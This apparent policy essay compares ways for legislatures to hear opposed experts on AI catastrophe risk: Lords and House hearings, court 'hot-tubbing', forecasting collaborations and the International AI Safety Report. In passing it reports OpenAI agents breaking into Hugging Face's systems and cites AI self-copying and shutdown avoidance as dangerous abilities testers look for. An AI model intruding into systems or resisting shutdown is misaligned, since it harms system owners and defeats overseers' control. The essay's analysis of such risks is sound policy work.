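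The committee recommended that the government use "red teaming", which means assigning people to attack a conclusion before adopting it. This is a good remedy for this kind of imbalance, and someone doing it for the existential risk section would probably have asked why the five-year estimate was missing.

### A verdict with a date on it

On 21 November 2024, nearly ten months after publication, the Lords debated the report. Lord Strasburger, who was not on the committee, praised it but said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development. He objected to the phrase "non-zero likelihood" and cited Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. Kamall, a committee member on the other side of that argument, repeated the finding on catastrophic risk and asked about mandatory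 safety tests. The inquiry ended with that debate, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*.

The committee's three-year judgements run until February 2027, and with two months left they had held up, as no AI catastrophe of the size the peers defined had struck Britain. The evidence behind those judgements has held up less well. The peers wrote that research suggested AI agents could not yet roam the internet carrying out sophisticated attacks, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also relied on Russell's point that the models could not carry out long-term plans, but by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours. That is a long way from outwitting humanity, but it is progress on long-term planning, which Russell had called the biggest piece of the puzzle.

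The ten-year judgement, which covers the period to early 2034, is the weaker one. The peers had asked for evidence about the next one to three years but then judged the next ten. Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo now expect decisive changes well before 2034, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still expects AGI around 2050. A committee reporting today could reach the same conclusion as the peers, but it would have to explain why it preferred the later forecast.

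The peers provided a way to check their verdict on catastrophe. Professor Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told them that nobody had agreed on what the warning signs would be. The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe could come about and what signs would precede it. They did not ask for a list of warning signs for existential risk, where the experts had disagreed most.

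## Which formats make experts answer one another?

Stuart Russell answered Phil Blunsom in front of the Lords because the chair put the same question to both men and then asked Russell to explain himself. Another chair might have moved on, and Congress, the courts and forecasting researchers have all tried procedures that make such exchanges depend less on a curious chair.

### An hour on one subject

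Under clause 2(j)(2) of House Rule XI, a committee can make an exception to the five-minute rule and let a few of its members, or its staff, question a witness at length, provided the majority and the minority get equal time. *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process* puts the limit at 30 minutes per side. Co-Equal (2019), a group that supports congressional oversight, traces the provision to 1997 and describes a long history of questioning by committee lawyers.

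If a committee lawyer questions two experts for 30 minutes and talks for ten of them, each expert has ten minutes to answer on a single subject. A member in an ordinary turn can give each of four witnesses about 45 seconds. The lawyer, who does not need to appeal to voters, can ask both experts for the chance of AGI by 2035, ask each why the other's figure is wrong, and follow up if an answer is evasive.

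The best-known recent dispute over questioning by staff lawyers concerned an official's accountability rather than expert testimony. In 2019 the House Judiciary Committee told Attorney General William Barr that he would face 60 minutes of questions from staff lawyers. The Justice Department called the committee's conditions "unprecedented and unnecessary", and Barr did not appear.

Extended questioning does not make experts answer one another unless the committee also seats them together. Even then, a lawyer may use the half hour to discredit the other party's expert instead of finding out why the two differ. A professional questioner also needs uninterrupted time. In 2018 Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee had a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, question Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused a Supreme Court nominee of assault. Mitchell's five-minute turns alternated with those of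 Democratic senators, which kept interrupting her line of questioning.

### Moving the chairs

From 2019 to 2022, the House had a Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, with six Democrats and six Republicans, to recommend ways for Congress to work better. The committee tried some of its recommendations itself, and The Fulcrum reported that in an early experiment, Democrats and Republicans took alternate seats on the dais.

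In February 2020 the political scientist Norman Ornstein told the committee that committees had "clung stubbornly" to one format, in which members sit on a dais above the witnesses and five-minute rounds alternate between the parties (Ornstein 2020). He thought it worked reasonably well for some hearings but criticized it, including the dais, as a way to hear experts.

The committee changed its rules in 2021 so that it could experiment with the structure of hearings. In the U.S. House's *Building a More Civil and Collaborative Congressional Culture*, the transcript of the first trial, the chair explained that members should be able to look at one another when they spoke and listened, and to extend a worthwhile exchange with a witness or colleague. Members of both parties sat mixed together around a table and questioned witnesses more flexibly.

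Members liked the roundtable format. William Timmons, the Republican vice chairman, told Roll Call (2021) that members could not have legitimate conversations in the current structure, adding, "We've proven that." The chair later told a U.S. House hearing that the committee had gone back to the dais only once, because of a technical fault. A successor subcommittee kept the roundtable and the staggered seating, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization in the 118th Congress*.

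In its final report to the U.S. House, the committee said that this approach had helped its members build productive relationships, and that their varied experience had helped generate 202 recommendations. The committee was judging its own work, and other features of it could explain the result. The parties had equal numbers, recommendations needed a two-thirds vote, and few voters have strong feelings about how Congress organizes itself.

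The Modernization Committee's trials were also meant to improve relations among members, and nobody seems to have measured whether witnesses who disagreed engaged with each other more. The House Oversight roundtable of April 2026 suggests that informal seating is not enough to make them do so, since Eli Crane's question to the whole panel about humanity's destruction drew only one reported direct answer. The trials did show that a House committee can replace the dais with a table under its own rules and at little cost.

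### How far apart the experts should be

Committee staff who want experts to argue with one another must also decide how strongly the experts should disagree. According to *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, 2004 research by Kevin Esterling, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, used three case studies and found that lawmakers' use of expert information depended on how uncertain and ambiguous the state of knowledge was. Forecasts of AI risk are among the most uncertain kinds of expert information, so legislators are more likely to use them if somebody separates the points that experts accept from those they dispute.

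In *How Much Disagreement is Good for Democratic Deliberation*, Esterling, Fung and Lee assigned more than 2,000 people to groups of about ten to discuss health care reform in California. Participants were more satisfied in groups with moderate ideological differences than in groups that were uniform or sharply divided. Greater satisfaction doesn't show that they learned more, and they were members of the public, not experts with reputations to defend. Still, the result is a reason to hesitate before pairing the most alarmed expert available with the most dismissive one.

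Staff would need some way to measure how far apart witnesses' views are. *Flexible Estimation of Policy Preferences for Witnesses in Committee Hearings* (Esterling and Park, 2024) presents a method for estimating which policies witnesses favor, because theories of how legislators and experts communicate often depend on how closely their preferences match. For AI risk, staff would also need to compare witnesses' forecasts. David Evan Harris and William Saunders wanted similar laws in September 2024, but only Saunders gave a probability of catastrophe.

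### What courts do with opposed experts

Judges regularly have to decide between experts who contradict each other. Australian courts and tribunals developed a way to hear them together, called concurrent expert evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". English courts later adopted it, and their Civil Procedure Rules set out the steps.

After the experts have written their own reports, the judge can order them to meet and write a joint statement listing the issues on which they agree and disagree, with a summary of their reasons for disagreeing. Nobody may refer at the trial to what they said in the meeting unless the parties consent, so an expert can concede a point or try out an argument without having it quoted back. Schumer wanted this kind of freedom for his forums, but the court procedure also produces a signed document.

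At the trial the experts give evidence side by side. The judge works through an agenda drawn from the disputed points and asks each expert for a view. The judge may then invite the other expert to comment or to question the first directly. The parties' lawyers can question the experts afterwards, but they are not supposed to repeat what the judge has already covered. Finally, the judge may summarize the experts' positions and ask them to confirm or correct the summary.

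At the July 2023 Senate hearing, such a check would have given Yoshua Bengio a clear chance to correct Blumenthal's summary of when the panel expected superhuman AI.

The case for concurrent evidence rests mostly on the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts who have tried it, including in a pilot in Manchester's courts in the early 2010s. One risk is that the more confident speaker wins. The format also relies on conditions that Congress lacks. Experts in English courts have a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the party paying them, and the judge must decide the case. Congressional witnesses have no comparable duty, and no member has to rule on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Two experts can still write a joint statement without a judge.

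### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023, around the time of Blumenthal's first "Oversight of AI" hearing, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. In the method used, adversarial collaboration, opponents investigate their dispute together and look for evidence that would change both sides' views.

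Half of the participants were skeptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists). The other half were specialists concerned about AI risk, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, which implies about 1,200 hours in all if the medians were close to the averages.

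At the start, the median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the project's arguments.

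The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that should resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even a good crux may settle little. Suppose a concerned expert thinks there is a 50 percent chance that testers will find such abilities, and a skeptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance.

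| | Concerned expert's p(doom) | Skeptic's p(doom) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| Testers find the abilities | 22% | 1% | 21 points |
| Testers do not find them | 18% | 0.02% | 18 points |

If the abilities appear, the skeptic's estimate rises about eightfold, but the gap widens to 21 percentage points. If they don't, the gap is 18 points. Assuming a 30 percent chance of finding them, midway between the two guesses, the expected gap is 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 18, or 18.9 points. On average, learning the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap, which is also roughly what the institute estimated for one of its top cruxes.

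### Why the gap stayed open

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas of mental work.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from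 AI, and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

The disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. Skeptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas skeptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

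Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum drew different lessons from this. One argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough. Another thought that the concerned group had little choice but to rely on theory, because they were predicting a break with the past while the skeptics could point to precedent.

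The participants' forecasts stayed far apart, but they found out where their disagreement came from, which is much of what it takes to reconcile it. Legislators could use these findings. For example, neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI abilities was a strong crux, so legislators would probably learn little about why experts disagree on catastrophe by asking about jobs. Legislators partly determine how well society will respond to danger, and they may know more about that than the experts do. Society's response also divided the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel in 2026. Some members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

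The study was small, and the concerned participants came largely through one social network. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 short-term forecasts that had come due by mid-2025, all from its earlier tournament on existential risks. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress. The scores therefore did not reveal a better track record that might have helped legislators choose between the camps.

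Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also seldom produce a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried one. About 34 percent of responses described a change in beliefs, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent described the effect on beliefs as complicated.

An algorithm can map part of the disagreement with less effort and without the opponents' help. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used one to sort arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast. The analysis reached the same broad conclusion as the collaboration, that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they hold different beliefs about causes and about what will happen, not because their morals differ. Committee staff could run something similar before choosing witnesses, though it would not show how the experts would respond to each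 other.

### Rivals who wrote a joint statement

Five prominent opponents in the AI debate have produced something close to the joint statement that a court would order. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In July 2025 some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had brought the group together, drafted a text that they rewrote until all of them accepted it.

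In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own. Both wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper, and agreed that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all.

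This left a much narrower dispute. The *AI 2027* group expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems could automate AI research, and gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that progress would still have to wait for real-world feedback. They had also written that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems managed to improve themselves in this way, which gives legislators a specific development to watch for.

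Opponents can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. All five expected that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, but the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed, because they thought strong AGI could plausibly arrive in 2027.

### Disagreement on the record for governments

The International AI Safety Report does something similar on a much larger scale. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, but made no policy recommendations.

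The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for handling disagreement, which date from February 2024. The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they do not. The chair tries to get the panel members to agree on the text and decides the wording if they cannot agree. Members who still object to a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page last updated in July 2025, still describes this option.

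Only the panel members, whom governments and international bodies nominate, have the right to record a dissent. Russell and Narayanan were senior advisers to the second edition, Kapoor was one of its writers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed it. The advisers and companies could send comments, which the writing team incorporated "where appropriate".

Bengio and colleagues often explain why experts disagree. They write that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Altman and Marcus had argued about AI's effect on jobs in May 2023 without explaining their disagreement as fully.

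On the automation of AI research, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, progress like that of 2018 to 2024 would happen in two years. The median AI forecasting expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Most of the gap disappeared once forecasters assumed the same level of AI ability, which suggests that the two groups differed mainly over whether AI would reach it.

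Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to AI that matches people at mental work, and call all four plausible without saying how likely each is. They also say the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of human control are uncertain. A legislator learns that experts disagree about these things but not how many hold each view. By contrast, the Lords committee reached a conclusion that its critics could then challenge.

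A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI could complete half-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. It said tasks of several hours were possible by 2027 if the trend continued. Anthropic's Mythos passed three hours in May 2026, three months after the edition was published.

### What each format demands

| Format | Time | Main cost | Public access | Who picks the experts | What a legislator gets |
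|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended questioning | Up to an hour | Staff preparation | Full | The chair, with some minority choices | Reasons, in a transcript |
| Roundtable hearing | Similar to an ordinary hearing | Almost nothing | Full | The chair, with some minority choices | A freer conversation |
| Concurrent evidence | Weeks of preparation, then hours or days in court | Experts' and lawyers' fees | Private meeting, public testimony | The parties, with the court's permission | A list of disputed points with reasons |
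| Adversarial collaboration | Eight weeks | About 1,200 hours of participants' time | Private discussion, published findings | The researchers | The sources of a dispute and signs to watch for |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year | More than 30 writers and a secretariat | Private drafting, published text | The chair and governments | A survey of evidence and disputes |

Slower formats reveal more about why experts differ, but their results may arrive after the vote. When the House committee was debating the moratorium in May 2025, Congress could not wait a year for expert advice, but it could have waited a week for two experts to write down what they disagreed about.

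In all of these formats, whoever picks the two opponents decides which disagreement gets examined. If the researchers in 2023 had paired concerned specialists with critics of present-day discrimination, they would have found different cruxes.

### What the public could lose

Explaining disagreements is only one purpose of a hearing. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) point out that public hearings also spread information through Congress, and that holding one is a way of paying attention to an issue. Few people would watch two forecasters discuss conditional probabilities for an hour, but Altman's appearance in May 2023 made headlines partly because a famous executive was telling senators what he feared.

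Hearings also hold powerful people to account, and a cooperative format can interfere with that. In New York, Menin asked four AI companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe, and the public saw that none of them would. If the companies' staff had first met privately with their critics to write a joint statement, they might have reported only that the experts disagreed about the figure. An executive has an employer to protect, so cannot easily act as an independent expert.

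Legislators would also give up some control. An agenda written by two experts on AGI would leave no room for Senator Padilla's question about languages other than English. Experts might even sincerely agree to treat the subject voters care about most as settled.

These objections are good reasons not to replace ordinary hearings, but weaker reasons never to try another format, since ordinary hearings do not always serve accountability either. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* recalls the hearings on the 2012 Benghazi attacks, where members used their questions to stress their own opinions and left Hillary Clinton almost no time to answer. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones describe a fight over border policy that shut down part of the government. Members of Congress may have been representing their constituents when they argued on Twitter, but a solution began to form only when they consulted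 experts about the border. Members can argue for their constituents and consult experts on different days.

### A hearing built from the parts

A House subcommittee could combine these methods without changing the House rules. If it wanted to know whether AI will soon automate AI research and what would follow, the chair and the ranking member could jointly invite Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who have already done much of the work. Company executives could appear at a separate hearing, under oath and in the usual format.

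A month before the hearing, staff send both men two questions. How likely is it that AI systems will carry out AI research without human help by the end of 2030? If they do, how likely is it that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2040? The two talk privately, then write a joint statement of about four pages, which the committee publishes a week before the hearing. The statement gives both men's answers, the points they agree on, their reasons for differing, and one event before the end of 2028 that would change each man's estimate, and by how much.

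At the hearing, everyone sits around one table, and the committee uses the hour of extended questioning to work through the disputed points. Each party's lawyer has half the hour. The chair then summarizes the two positions and asks the witnesses to correct the summary. Members still get five minutes each, so a member who cares more about jobs or languages can ask about them.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
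| Two opening statements | 10 minutes |
| Extended questioning on the joint statement | 60 minutes |
| The chair's summary and the witnesses' corrections | 10 minutes |
| Fifteen members, five minutes each | 75 minutes |
| Total | 2 hours 35 minutes |

This is an hour longer than the usual hearing with four witnesses and fifteen members. To avoid suggesting that experts are evenly split, staff print the results of recent expert surveys beside the joint statement. A year later, the committee asks both witnesses for a two-page update, because a forecast about AI research made in 2026 may be badly out of date by then.

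The committee cannot make the two men agree on a text. If they don't, it can publish two lists of disputed points, and the lawyers can start with the items that appear on both.
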